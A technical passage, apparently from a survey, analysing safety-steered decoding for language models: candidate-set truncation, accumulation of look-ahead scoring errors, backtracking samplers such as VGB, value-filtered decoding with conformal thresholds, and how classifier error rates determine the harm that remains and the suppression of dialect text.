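CAIF has the lowest toxicity and the lowest perplexity, and Sitdikov and colleagues call its performance dramatically better. But its perplexity is suspiciously far below the unsteered model's. Avoiding toxicity would not obviously make text that much more predictable. A more likely explanation is that CAIF samples from only 20 tokens, which removes the improbable words that raise perplexity.

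The two DExperts rows support this explanation. Changing only the sampling, from top-p to the top 20 tokens, lowered perplexity by 12.2 points, 70% of the difference between DExperts and CAIF. It also lowered toxicity probability by 1.1 points, about a quarter of the difference. Truncation therefore seems to account for most of CAIF's advantage in perplexity and a smaller part of its advantage in toxicity. This assumes truncation affects both methods equally, which is uncertain without a run of CAIF on a larger set of tokens. The table also lacks the natural baseline, unsteered GPT-2 sampling from its top 20 tokens.

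Perplexities from different papers are even harder to compare. Deng and Raffel list nearly the same values as Sitdikov and colleagues for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, but 11.31 instead of 25.5 for unsteered GPT-2. They took most of their baseline figures from two earlier papers, which may not have measured perplexity in the same way. CAIF's 15.0 is a large improvement on the unsteered model if the baseline is 25.5, but a moderate deterioration if it is 11.31.

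Perplexity would be a poor measure of faithfulness even if everyone calculated it the same way. In the A/B/C example, the perplexity of the first token under the base model is 2.45 for unsteered output and 3.48 for the exact target, which includes the rare token C more often. The truncated sampler, which can't produce C, also scores 2.45. It therefore appears to steer the model without any drawback, although it misses a quarter of the target.

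Making text more probable also does not reliably improve answers. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared eight ways of generating text, including top-k sampling, on six benchmarks with Qwen and Olmo models. Changing a method's settings almost always made its answers more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. For a fixed method and dataset, however, answers that a model gave a higher probability were often more likely to be correct.

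CAIF did worse than DExperts on the most toxic prompts. When Sitdikov and colleagues grouped prompts by toxicity, CAIF had the lower toxicity probability in every group below 0.75. Above that, DExperts had the lower probability, but its perplexity rose sharply. A shortage of harmless candidates would explain this result. After a sufficiently toxic prompt, the base model's 100 most likely next tokens might all be toxic, and reweighting can't produce a token outside those 100. Sitdikov and colleagues didn't test this explanation by enlarging the set.

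The weight might also be the problem. If the classifier scores the prompt along with each candidate, a very toxic prompt could push every score close to 1. An exponent of −5 would then favour a candidate scoring 0.90 over one scoring 0.95 by a factor of only 1.3. Recording the lowest toxicity score among the candidates and running the same prompts with 1,000 candidates would help distinguish the two explanations.

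### The case for truncation

Truncation saves time and also protects against incoherent output. Many low-ranked tokens make no sense in context, and the classifier usually doesn't detect this. A toxicity classifier, for example, may well give gibberish a very low toxicity score, and the sampler would then select it if the classifier's score is weighted heavily.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) gives this argument for a related method, which steers by comparing the model's probabilities with and without a prompt. If the prompted model assigns a token a very low probability, the sampler should avoid it even when the steering signal favours it. The paper acknowledges that using a probability threshold to exclude these tokens departs from the method's probabilistic interpretation, but reports that it works well in practice. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow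 their system prompts more closely, also reranks only the top k tokens, to keep the text plausible and save computation.

In the A/B/C example, a short list also reduces the error from too much steering. With fifth-power weights, the first-token distribution is 0.61 away from the Bayes target when the full vocabulary is scored and 0.56 away when C is excluded. Excluding C leaves out most of the probability in the fifth-power distribution, but this helps because that distribution is a poor target.

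*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of top-k sampling. The ordinary version rescales the probabilities at every step, which distorts the relative probabilities of whole texts in the same way as a token-level filter. The global version keeps every text made up entirely of top-k tokens and preserves their relative probabilities under the base model. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so Gareev and colleagues approximated it with 500 rounds of Metropolis–Hastings per text. They used four Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

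They then measured how closely collections of generated texts resembled human writing, using a score called MAUVE that runs from 0 to 1. These are the results for the largest model:

| k | Ordinary top-k | Global top-k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.377 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 0.489 | 0.154 |
| 10,000 | 0.515 | 0.431 |
| All 50,432 tokens | 0.587 | 0.534 |

The two versions are identical when k covers the whole vocabulary, so the difference in the last row is only noise. At k = 100, the version that preserves relative probabilities was far worse. Its texts were shorter and more repetitive, and often contained stray symbols or code fragments.

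Gareev and colleagues offer several reasons, one of which concerns repetition. When a model is stuck in a loop, nearly all its probability is on a few tokens. Suppose the top k tokens hold 95% of the probability in a loop and 85% in varied prose. Ordinary top-k sampling divides token probabilities by these shares at every step, so over 50 tokens it raises the probability of the prose, relative to the loop, by a factor of (0.95/0.85)^50, or about 260. The global version removes this accidental penalty on loops. It also makes short texts more likely relative to long ones, because it removes the boost that ordinary top-k sampling gives a text at each step.

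This finding matters when combining a candidate set with sequential Monte Carlo. If the program treats truncation as another filter, the correction factor includes the candidates' share of the base probability, and the weights steer the drafts towards the global version and its repetitive texts. Treating the ordinary top-k model as the base model is safer. The program first rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1, so the weights correct only for the classifier.

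Very small candidate sets also scored poorly in the same table. Ordinary top-k sampling scored 0.377 at k = 100 and 0.084 at k = 10, compared with 0.587 for no truncation, and the smaller models show the same decline. On this evidence, choosing each token from only the top 20 makes a model's writing less human-like overall, even if it makes individual sentences more fluent. However, the experiments used small models writing without a prompt and had no human judges. A chat model answering a specific question may need far fewer candidates.

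*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) examines the same problem in human writing. It defines the blind spot as the set of tokens that a truncation rule excludes, and the exclusion rate as how often the tokens people choose fall in that set.

### Evidence on the size of the set

The most direct test of the lost-mass argument is in Deng and Raffel's full results, although it dates from 2023 and uses GPT-2 Large. They steered the model towards positive sentiment with 20 and with 50 candidates, at six steering strengths. The table gives the percentage of positive continuations for negative prompts, which the unsteered model never continued positively. The perplexity figures also include neutral prompts.

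| Strength | Positive, 20 candidates | Positive, 50 candidates | Perplexity, 20 | Perplexity, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 18.0 |
| 30 | 43.9 | 52.3 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| 60 | 53.2 | 63.6 | 25.1 | 39.2 |

The benefit of the larger set grew from 2.4 percentage points at the lowest strength to 10.4 at the highest. For positive prompts steered towards negative sentiment, it grew from 6.1 points to 16.0. For neutral prompts steered towards positive sentiment, it was never much more than half a point, presumably because the top 20 tokens already included plenty of positive ones. These results match the formula, which predicts that the excluded tokens matter when the prompt works against the steering and the weights are strong.

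The larger set also had higher perplexity at every strength, so comparing the sets at equal strength makes it look worse than it is. With 20 candidates and a strength of 60, 53.2% of continuations were positive and perplexity was 25.1. With 50 candidates and a strength of 30, the results were almost the same, at 52.3% and 25.0, but the text was more varied, with a score for distinct word pairs of 0.81 instead of 0.73. The smaller set was more effective at perplexities of about 21 or 22, where it reached 51% positive and the larger set reached 42%. A small set is a reasonable choice for moderate steering, but its gains level off sooner.

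In the toxicity experiment, the number of candidates made little difference. At a strength of 10, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 7.6% with 20 candidates and 6.9% with 50. At a strength of 100, it was 0.5% with 20 and 0.4% with 50. The prompts were all non-toxic, so harmless candidates were probably never scarce. Troshin and colleagues repeated their toxicity comparison with 40 candidates instead of 20, and their one-pass model again performed about as well as RAD.

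Work from 2026 mostly keeps the number of candidate tokens fixed or changes how the program picks them. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classifier with a table of how characteristic each token is of a style. At each step, the method takes the top 100 tokens and multiplies the probabilities of the most characteristic half by a constant. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote texts for three reading levels, GPT-4o judged 64.7% of them to be at the intended level with a constant of 2.7, and 84.5% with a constant of 4.5. Accuracy was lower with constants of 7.4 and 12.2 than with 4.5.

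An and colleagues attribute the fall to over-steering, in which the sampler picks characteristic words that don't fit the context. Limiting the choice to 100 plausible tokens evidently doesn't prevent this. They didn't vary the size of the set, so the best constant might be different with 50 or 500 candidates. Their design does limit how much probability is lost by excluding tokens, because no token can have more than 4.5 times the weight of another. Even if the excluded tokens held 5% of the base probability and should all have had the higher weight, they would account for at most 19% of the reweighted probability.

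A fixed number of candidates is more than needed when the model is confident and may be too few when it isn't. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) instead sets the cutoff at each step by finding where the model's scores drop sharply. It keeps only "Paris" after "The capital of France is" and eight tokens after "The next word could be". With a classifier, steps like these would need at most eight classifier runs instead of 100. But the method was designed for coherent text without steering, and the classifier can't change the output when only one token is kept. The method would therefore fail in the same situation as the entropy rule, when the base model is confident about something harmful.

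The source of the candidates can matter as well as their number. *FutureBridge* (2026) describes a system in which a small and a large language model both propose next tokens and a trained scorer chooses among them. With Qwen3-1.7B as the small model, average accuracy on mathematics problems was 50.4%. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points when all candidates came from the small model and by 2.1 when all came from the large one. Replacing the trained scorer with the large model's probabilities, while keeping the joint pool, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. In this case, the trained scorer therefore helped somewhat more than the joint pool did. A safety system could similarly add candidates from a more cautious model when the base model proposes nothing harmless, though mathematics results are only loosely relevant to that use.

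### Choosing a candidate set

The lost-mass formula makes it possible to choose a size by measurement, because the base model already supplies e at every step.

1. Fix the weight and the steering strength first, since the required size depends on both.
2. Collect a few hundred prefixes from steered responses. Include prompts that pull towards harmful text, because ordinary prompts will make almost any size look adequate.
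3. At each prefix, score the proposed candidates to get v. Then draw perhaps 50 of the excluded tokens in proportion to their base probabilities and score those to estimate u.
4. Calculate the lost mass, and choose the smallest set that keeps it below a chosen limit, such as 5%, at nearly all prefixes.
5. Compare text from several sizes using human or independent automated judges, and look at a sample of the excluded tokens with high weights.

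Suppose the candidates hold 96% of the base probability and have an average weight of 0.5, while the tokens sampled from outside the set average 0.8. The lost mass is 0.032/0.512, or about 6%. If a higher strength lowers the averages to 0.05 and 0.4, the lost mass rises to 25%, and the developer needs either a larger set or a lower strength. With strong weights, the estimate of u can be far too low, because a few rare tokens may account for most of the average and 50 draws can easily miss them. Scoring the whole vocabulary at a few prefixes is a useful check.

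The last step matters because the formula doesn't correct for inaccurate scores. If the excluded tokens with high weights are sensible words, the set is too small. If they are gibberish, losing their mass does no harm, and a larger set would make the text worse.

Keeping enough tokens to cover a set share of the base probability is usually better than keeping a fixed number. Covering 99% holds e at 1% or less, whereas the top 100 tokens might cover nearly everything at one step and much less at the next. A maximum number of candidates is still needed to limit computation. For exponential weights with rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio of u to v can't exceed exp(strength), which also limits the lost mass. This limit is useful only for mild steering. With 99% coverage, it is 2.7% at a strength of 1 but 99.6% at RAD's lowest strength of 10.

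The list should include the end marker whatever its rank. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) notes that a text generated with top-k sampling can end only if the end marker is among the k most probable tokens. If the marker is left out, a steered model that has reached a harmless stopping point might have to continue into something worse. In a chat model, it also makes sense to include the usual first words of a refusal when scoring the first token.

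Finally, the program should record the best harmlessness score in each candidate set. Even when every candidate scores badly, rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the sampler still produces a token and the problem is easy to miss. If the best score is bad, the program can score the next few hundred tokens in the ranking, go back to an earlier point in the response, or refuse.

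## Errors in scoring unfinished text

Even with a large enough candidate set, token-level steering depends on accurate look-ahead scores, which a program can only estimate. Small errors in the estimates can build up over a long response. Letting the sampler delete tokens it has already written limits the damage, as does using the score only to decide which tokens to forbid.

### Where the errors come from

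Most methods learn the look-ahead score from sampled completions, as FUDGE does. Einbinder and colleagues, for instance, drew 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts. They trained a small network to predict whether the response would be harmless from the base model's activations at each token.

Rohatgi and colleagues attribute the errors in learned scores to too few samples, models that can't represent the true score, and training that doesn't find the best fit. Having too few samples matters most when the wanted outcome is rare. Weights multiply probabilities, so relative error matters more than absolute error. If a tenth of the completions from a prefix are harmless, estimating that share to within about 10% of its value takes 900 completions. If one in a hundred is harmless, it takes 9,900. A learned score needs far fewer completions per prefix because it pools data from similar prefixes,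 but it can be wrong when prefixes it treats as similar lead to different endings.

Classifiers also score prefixes less reliably when they differ from the training text. Steering deliberately produces prefixes that the base model rarely generates, so training text sampled from the base model contains few examples of them. The mismatch is probably worst for a ready-made toxicity classifier trained only on finished comments. Such a classifier has seen few texts that stop at "I could kill", and its training data doesn't show how often the base model continues with "for a sandwich". Its score is therefore an unreliable estimate of whether the text so far is toxic, while steering requires an estimate of whether the finished text will be.

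Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, expect a scorer's accuracy to depend on how unusual the prefix is. They trained a small language model to write balanced strings of brackets. It made no errors on ordinary strings but made some after prefixes with an unusual mix of brackets. They observed this in a language model, but a classifier also learns from examples and could fail for the same reason.

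A learned score can also rank prefixes well and still be a poor estimate of probability. In the first quarter of a response, the network trained by Einbinder and colleagues gave a random harmless response a higher score than a random harmful one about 95% of the time on all three of their datasets. However, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.13 to 0.20. The training method probably contributed to this gap, because it gave errors on harmful responses a weight of 0.7 and errors on harmless ones a weight of 0.3. That weighting alone would turn a true 90% chance of a harmless ending into a prediction of 79%. Scores like these are good enough for ranking prefixes but less suitable as importance weights.

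### How a small error grows with length

Rohatgi and colleagues show the effect of a small error with the task of writing random strings of *a*'s and *b*'s without a *c*. Exact scores make *a* and *b* equally likely at every step. If the estimated score is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an *a*, the sampler picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

The table gives the resulting total variation distance from the target.

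| Length in tokens | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.37 |
| 1,600 | 0.66 |

The distance between the target and the sampler's output grows roughly with the square root of the text's length, so a text 16 times as long has about four times the error. This growth slows as the distance approaches its maximum of 1. The share of a's in the sampler's output stays 2.4 percentage points too high, but the share varies less at random in longer texts, so the excess is easier to detect. At 400 tokens, strings with at least 205 a's make up 33% of the target and 69% of the sampler's output.

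With a relative error of fixed size at each step, the total variation distance grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Each step adds KL divergence at most proportional to the square of the error. These amounts add up over the response, and the total variation distance is at most the square root of half their sum.

Measuring the harm rate would not detect the problem, because no output contains a c. Similarly, the score used with a chat model might slightly favour a cheerful tone. Every response would pass the safety check, but long responses would be noticeably more cheerful than they should be.

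Sequential Monte Carlo can correct this and other errors in look-ahead scores. In the example, the effective sample size at 400 tokens would be about 40% of the number of drafts.

Rohatgi and colleagues also ran the task with scores a network learned from sampled completions, instead of scores with an error they had chosen. Token-level sampling was again further from the target than their method (described below), and the difference increased with length.

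### A score that arrives one token late

In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the sampler gets no guidance. The base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and every 1 multiplies a text's final weight by e, or about 2.7. Under the target distribution, each token is therefore a 1 with probability 2.7/3.7, or 73%.

Suppose the estimated score of each prefix is the exact score of the prefix one token shorter. This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it doesn't depend on the newest token. So 0 and 1 get the same score at every step, and the sampler reproduces the base model. A 100-token text contains about 50 ones when it should contain about 73, and the total variation distance from the target distribution is about 0.98.

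Real classifiers may have a milder form of this delay when a word's meaning depends on what follows. "Shoot" could precede "the photos" or "the hostages", and a classifier that can't anticipate either continuation will score "shoot" much like any other verb. The score shows whether "shoot" was a good choice only after "photos" or "hostages" appears, when a sampler that only moves forward can no longer change the word.

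### When errors don't build up

The errors stay small if the estimated scores are consistent, meaning they are the exact look-ahead scores for some other final weight. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in this case the errors don't grow with length.

Intermediate scores cancel, as exact scores do, when the score of every prefix equals the average of the scores one token later, even if the scores are wrong. The sampler then draws exactly from the base model's distribution multiplied by the final weights, including any errors in them. If those weights are within 10% of the correct ones, the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the correct one is at most 0.05 for a text of any length.

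The scores in the abc example fail this test. The estimates one letter later average 5% more than the prefix's own estimate when the prefix ends in b, and about 5% less when it ends in a. These discrepancies multiply together and remain in the probability of the finished text.

A network that predicts scores directly is not guaranteed to be consistent. Consistency can be guaranteed by defining the score as the probability that a second language model gives the prefix, divided by the probability that the base model gives it. The averages then match because the second model's next-token probabilities add up to 1. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding that such implicit scores guide generation better than directly learned ones, but they add that implicit scores may be harder to learn.

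### A sampler that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, which extends token-level reweighting by letting the program delete the last token instead of adding one. At each step, the program weights each possible next token as usual, by its base probability times the estimated score of the extended prefix. It weights deletion by the estimated score of the current prefix, then picks a move with probability proportional to its weight.

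If the scores are exact, the average score one token later equals the score of the current prefix, and the program deletes half the time. It deletes more often when that average is lower than the prefix's score. For example, if a prefix has an estimated score of 0.6 but the scores one token later average 0.2, the chance of deletion is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

This makes delayed scores useful again. In the example with 0s and 1s, the program still adds both digits equally often, but after it adds a digit, the scores of the continuations show whether that digit was a good choice. The program deletes 0s 65% of the time and 1s only 41% of the time, so 1s remain more often.

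VGB generalises a random walk from theoretical computer science that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989. In the long run, the walk moves from any prefix to a given extension exactly as often as it moves back, so finished responses come up in proportion to their base probability times their final weight, which is the target. Errors in the intermediate scores change how long the walk spends on unfinished text, but not the relative frequencies of finished responses.

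The guarantee holds if the program has the exact final weight and every intermediate estimate is within some fixed factor of the true score. The output can then be as close to the target as desired. The number of steps grows with the square of the response length and the fourth power of the error factor, so if the estimates are wrong by a factor of two, the program may need 16 times as many steps as it would with exact scores.

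The walk can take many steps even with good scores. For a 200-token response, the bound is on the order of the length squared, or 40,000 steps, compared with 200 for ordinary generation. The walk may also stop at an unfinished text, and the program then has to start again, which raises the bound to the order of the length cubed, or eight million steps. A known modification brings this back down to the square. These figures leave out constants and describe the worst case.

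Learned scores rarely come with a limit on their error at every prefix, so Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a much weaker result for scores that are accurate only on average. For 200-token responses, even with a negligible average error, it guarantees only that at least 90% of the target's responses are no more than about 96,000 times rarer in the output than they should be.

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped VGB at the first finished response, which saves time but, as they acknowledge, can bias the output. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B to write test cases for a Python function and compared 1,000 correct outputs from each method with the target, repeating the comparison 20 times. The error in the length distribution was 70 (standard error 8) for VGB and 92 (standard error 7) for token-level sampling. The two methods did about equally well on the types of data in the test cases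 and on the share of distinct outputs (37% for both).

VGB also helped without any learned score when the same model wrote sentences that avoid the letter "e". A simple rule gave any text without an "e" a score that rose by a constant factor with each token. Across a broad range of constants, GPT-4o-mini judged the results more coherent than those of the ordinary filter. Rohatgi and colleagues say that the benefits of VGB mostly require extra computation. These experiments used short texts and small models, so they don't show whether the method would need too much computation for a chat model.

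### Backtracking with a limited number of deletions

Botta and colleagues use a simpler form of backtracking. When a classifier flags an error in the current prefix, the program deletes the last few tokens, replaces them with the base model's most probable tokens, and then continues sampling. The program can backtrack only a fixed number of times per response. The method is designed to produce a correct output, not to sample from the Bayes target.

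The experiment with brackets shows why deleting a single token is often not enough. When the model made a mistake on the token right after a prefix and then tried again from the same prefix, it completed the string correctly 33% of the time. Deleting more of the prefix before trying again greatly improved this rate.

| Tokens deleted | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
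| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

The prefix was evidently part of the problem, even though it contained no error. Going back to an earlier point in the text gave the model a chance to produce a more familiar prefix.

In practice, a classifier has to trigger the deletions. Botta and colleagues trained a very small one on 792 strings, half of which contained a mistake by the model. With up to four deletions of six tokens each, accuracy on the difficult prefixes rose to 92%. The benefit was smaller on 10,000 new prompts with an unusual mix of brackets. Four deletions of four tokens each reduced errors from 462 to 200 with ordinary sampling, but only from 240 to 179 with top-p sampling, which already excludes many improbable tokens.

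In another experiment, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote test cases for a Python function. With backtracking, 71.4% of the requested test cases were both correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% for the best result from ordinary sampling. The standard errors were 1.1 and 4.2 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. A classifier that returned random scores achieved 66.3%, which suggests that deleting tokens at random helps little.

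A cautious threshold worked better in this task. Deleting only when the classifier gave the prefix less than a 10% chance of being correct produced 71.4% distinct correct test cases, compared with 67.6% at a 50% threshold. Only four deletions were available for up to 384 tokens, so a false alarm could use up one needed to fix a later error. More complex classifiers detected errors slightly more accurately on held-out text (97% against 96%) but produced no more correct test cases, so higher held-out accuracy does not always improve steering.

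### Value-filtered decoding

Another way to deal with unreliable scores is to rely on them less. Einbinder and colleagues' value-filtered decoding uses the estimated look-ahead score only to forbid tokens that score below a threshold. The resulting next-token distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model's of any that avoids the forbidden tokens.

With exact scores, any threshold above 0 would remove every harmful response, because a finished harmful response has a look-ahead score of 0. The threshold would determine only how early the filter acts. Once the first token passed the threshold, the sampler would always have a next token that also passed, because the possible scores one token later average to the current score, so at least one of them must be at least as high.

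The output still differs from the Bayes target. In the A/B/C example, a threshold of 0.15 permits all three openings and so has the same bias towards A as an ordinary token-level filter, while a threshold of 0.25 forbids A. The filter is meant to leave harmless responses alone, and its main theoretical result concerns how often it fails to do so.

The theorem limits the share of harmless base-model responses that the filter would alter. For a prompt whose responses are harmless with probability p and a threshold of c, this share is at most

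c/(1−c) × (1−p)/p

If 80% of responses are harmless, the limit is 6% for a threshold of 0.2 and 25% for a threshold of 0.5. When the limit covers many prompts, the second factor is averaged over the prompts that produced the harmless responses.

The proof tracks the odds of a harmful ending, (1−V)/V, where V is the exact look-ahead score. Among responses that turn out harmless, the average next value of these odds equals the current value. In the A/B/C example, the odds start at 0.64/0.36, or 1.78. They become 4 after A, 1 after B and 0.11 after C. A third of the harmless responses begin with A, 41.7% with B and 25% with C, so the average is still 1.78.

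If the value of a fair game can't fall below zero, the chance that it ever reaches a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level (Ville's inequality). The filter acts when the odds exceed (1−c)/c, so the formula is the starting odds divided by this level. In the example, a threshold of 0.25 gives a limit of 59%. The filter would actually alter 33% of harmless responses, those that begin with A.

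The formula doesn't hold for estimated scores, because they don't behave like a fair game. Einbinder and colleagues instead set the threshold by experiment, using a technique called conformal risk control. They generate responses with the base model, keep the harmless ones and record each one's lowest score. The filter would alter a response exactly when this score is below the threshold. With 860 harmless responses and a limit of 5%, they would choose the highest threshold that would alter no more than 42 of them.

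This guarantee holds for any scoring model, however inaccurate, as long as new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. A poor scoring model lowers the threshold and so reduces protection, but it doesn't increase interference with harmless responses. Because the guarantee covers only the average over all harmless responses, interference could still be much more frequent on one sensitive topic. The guarantee also places no limit on harmful output.

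In the experiments, the rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the chosen limit. The table shows the results on HH-RLHF, where 84% of the base model's responses were harmless.

| Limit on unnecessary interventions | Responses left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
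| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

At the 5% limit, the filter had no measurable effect on the share of harmless responses. It altered 17% of all responses, and only about 4 of those 17 percentage points can have been harmless already. It must therefore have altered most of the harmful responses, but many of the replacements were apparently harmful too, which couldn't happen with exact scores. The share of harmless responses rose substantially only with a limit of 45%, at which more than half of all responses changed.

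Interventions can also make a response worse. In an example from Einbinder and colleagues, a user asks how to make a pipe for smoking crack. The base model's response discourages the idea, while the filtered response begins to explain how to make one.

The filter still changed fewer responses than the alternatives, which changed every one. On HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, it offered the best trade-off between harmlessness and similarity to the base model. Its trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness was similar to or somewhat better than the other methods', and it had no advantage in helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF.

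The program checks up to 40 sampled tokens at each step and uses the one with the highest score if all of them fail. This fallback was rare except at the 85% limit on HH-RLHF, where its rate was 68%. Generation slowed from 69 tokens per second at the 5% limit to 45 at the 85% limit.

### Thresholds and graded weights with inaccurate scores

Einbinder and colleagues argue that a threshold tolerates score errors better than exponential weights do. Suppose no score is wrong by more than η. With exponential weights and a steering strength of λ, the errors can shift the next-token distribution by a total variation distance of at most tanh(λη/2), which is about λη/2 for small errors. With a threshold, an error matters only if it moves a token's score across the threshold, so tokens with scores further than η from the threshold are unaffected.

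In the A/B/C example, the true scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose the estimates can be wrong by up to 0.1. With a threshold of 0.35, these errors can't change the distribution, but with exponential weights of strength 5, they can move it by 0.24. With a threshold of 0.45, an estimate of 0.44 for B excludes it. The sampler then always opens with C, when it should open with B 75% of the time, and the distance is 0.75.

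A threshold is therefore more robust to scoring errors when nearly all tokens are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Exponential weights are more robust when many tokens score near the threshold, especially at low strength. Both results describe a single step, and errors can still build up over a response.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the filter chooses tokens with a higher average true score than exponential weights do. They consider harmful errors, which push every estimate towards or across the threshold. In simulations with a 50-token vocabulary, the filter had the higher average in every case they list. However, the comparison favours the filter, because the filter requires every token to reach the threshold, while the exponential weights are only strong enough for the average to reach it. In one simulation, the filter's advantage was 0.25 with random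 errors of up to 0.2, and 0.19 with the harmful kind, so the harmful errors reduced the advantage rather than causing it.

### Adding noise to the scores

To test robustness directly, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the scores at every step and compared the filter with controlled decoding, which uses exponential weights. They measured the noise relative to the normal variation of the scores, so noise at level 1 varied as much as the scores did. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses, with standard errors, for three of the five noise levels.

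| Dataset | Method | No noise | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Filter | 93.5 ± 1.7 | 92.5 ± 1.9 | 94.5 ± 1.6 |
| | Exponential weights | 90.5 ± 2.1 | 89.0 ± 2.2 | 89.0 ± 2.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Filter | 93.5 ± 1.7 | 85.0 ± 2.5 | 87.5 ± 2.3 |
| | Exponential weights | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 82.5 ± 2.7 | 79.5 ± 2.9 |
| BeaverTails | Filter | 92.5 ± 1.9 | 89.0 ± 2.2 | 89.5 ± 2.2 |
| | Exponential weights | 88.5 ± 2.3 | 90.0 ± 2.1 | 87.0 ± 2.4 |

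The filter had the higher harmless rate in 14 of the 15 comparisons, which Einbinder and colleagues present as evidence of its robustness. But without noise, only the difference on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearly larger than chance would explain. On the other two datasets, the error bars overlap.

The difference on PKU-SafeRLHF is large mostly because the filter was steering more strongly than the exponential weights. The filter's limit on unnecessary interventions was 85%, the most aggressive setting in the paper. The exponential weights had a strength of 0.2, the lowest in the paper, at which no token can get more than 1.22 times the weight of another. The base model's responses were harmless 76% of the time, so these weights had little effect even with accurate scores.

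A better measure of robustness is how much each method loses as the noise increases. Between no noise and level 2, the filter lost 6 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the exponential weights lost nothing. On BeaverTails, the filter lost 3 points and the weights lost 1.5. On HH-RLHF, the filter gained 1 point and the weights lost 1.5. These results don't show that exponential weights are more fragile. At a strength of 0.2, even completely wrong scores can move a next-token distribution by no more than 0.1, so the weights could hardly be fragile. A fairer test would compare the two methods at strengths that give them the same harmless rate without noise.

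Random noise also does less harm than the errors of a real scoring model. Noise drawn afresh at each step favours different tokens each time, so its effects partly cancel out. A learned score, however, may favour the same wrong tokens throughout a response, as with the extra 10% for every a in the abc example. Training several scoring models on different amounts of data and comparing the resulting outputs would be a more realistic test.

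The harmless rates depend on a single judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It labelled the responses used to train the scoring network and also decided whether the steered responses were harmless, so the network was trained to predict the verdicts of the judge that later evaluated it. Einbinder and colleagues checked 280 of the judge's labels, half of them harmful, and disagreed with 24 (8.6%). That rate is larger than all but one of the differences between the two methods in the table.

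## Errors in judging what is harmful

Einbinder and colleagues disagreed with about one in twelve of their judge's labels, and the classifiers that supply steering weights make the same kind of mistake. Even a perfect sampler reproduces the classifiers' mistakes, because those mistakes are part of the target distribution.

### How much harm remains after filtering

Three rates determine how much harm remains. The base rate h is the share of the base model's responses that are harmful. The miss rate m is the share of harmful responses that the classifier passes, and the false-positive rate f is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If the sampler draws exactly from the responses that pass, then

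remaining harm = h × m / (h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − f))

Suppose 5% of the base model's responses are harmful, and the classifier passes 10% of harmful responses and rejects 5% of harmless ones. Of 10,000 responses, 500 are harmful, and 50 of those pass. Of the 9,500 harmless responses, 9,025 pass. The output therefore contains 50 harmful responses in 9,075, or 0.55%. The filter cuts the harm rate by a factor of about nine, but it discards 475 harmless responses, slightly more than the 450 harmful ones it removes.

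The miss rate matters far more here than the false-positive rate. Halving the miss rate lowers the remaining harm to 0.28%, while halving the false-positive rate lowers it only to 0.54%. Accuracy, which combines the two, is a poor guide because this classifier is right 94.75% of the time, while a program that passed every output would be right 95% of the time.

The filter multiplies the odds of harm by m/(1 − f), or about 0.105, so the result depends heavily on the prompts.

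| Harmful before filtering | Harmful after filtering |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.55% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 9.5% |

The average can therefore be low even when the rate is high for users who write hostile prompts. The table also assumes that the classifier makes errors equally often on every kind of prompt, which is optimistic for prompts designed to produce unusual text.

The same formula covers graded weights if we replace m with the average weight of harmful responses and 1 − f with the average weight of harmless ones. If the weight is the harmlessness score, and harmful text scores 0.1 on average and harmless text 0.95, the remaining harm is again 0.55%.

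### How a group's share of the output shrinks

False positives do more damage when they fall mostly on one group. Suppose 10% of the base model's harmless text is in a dialect that the classifier partly mistakes for harmful language. This text gets a harmlessness score s of 0.70, and other harmless text gets 0.95. If outputs are weighted by s, the dialect's share of harmless output falls from 10% to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.855), or 7.6%. The table gives its share under other weights, where x = 1 − s is the harmfulness score.

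| Weight | Dialect's share |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| s | 7.6% |
| s^5 | 2.4% |
| x^(−5) | 0.001% |
| 1 if s is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 10% |
| 1 if s is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0% |

None of the suppressed text is harmful. The fifth power removes three quarters of the dialect's share, and the negative power, which CAIF uses, removes nearly all of it. A threshold leaves the dialect's share unchanged if both scores are above it, but removes the dialect completely if the threshold falls between the two scores.

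### Two studies of detoxification from 2021

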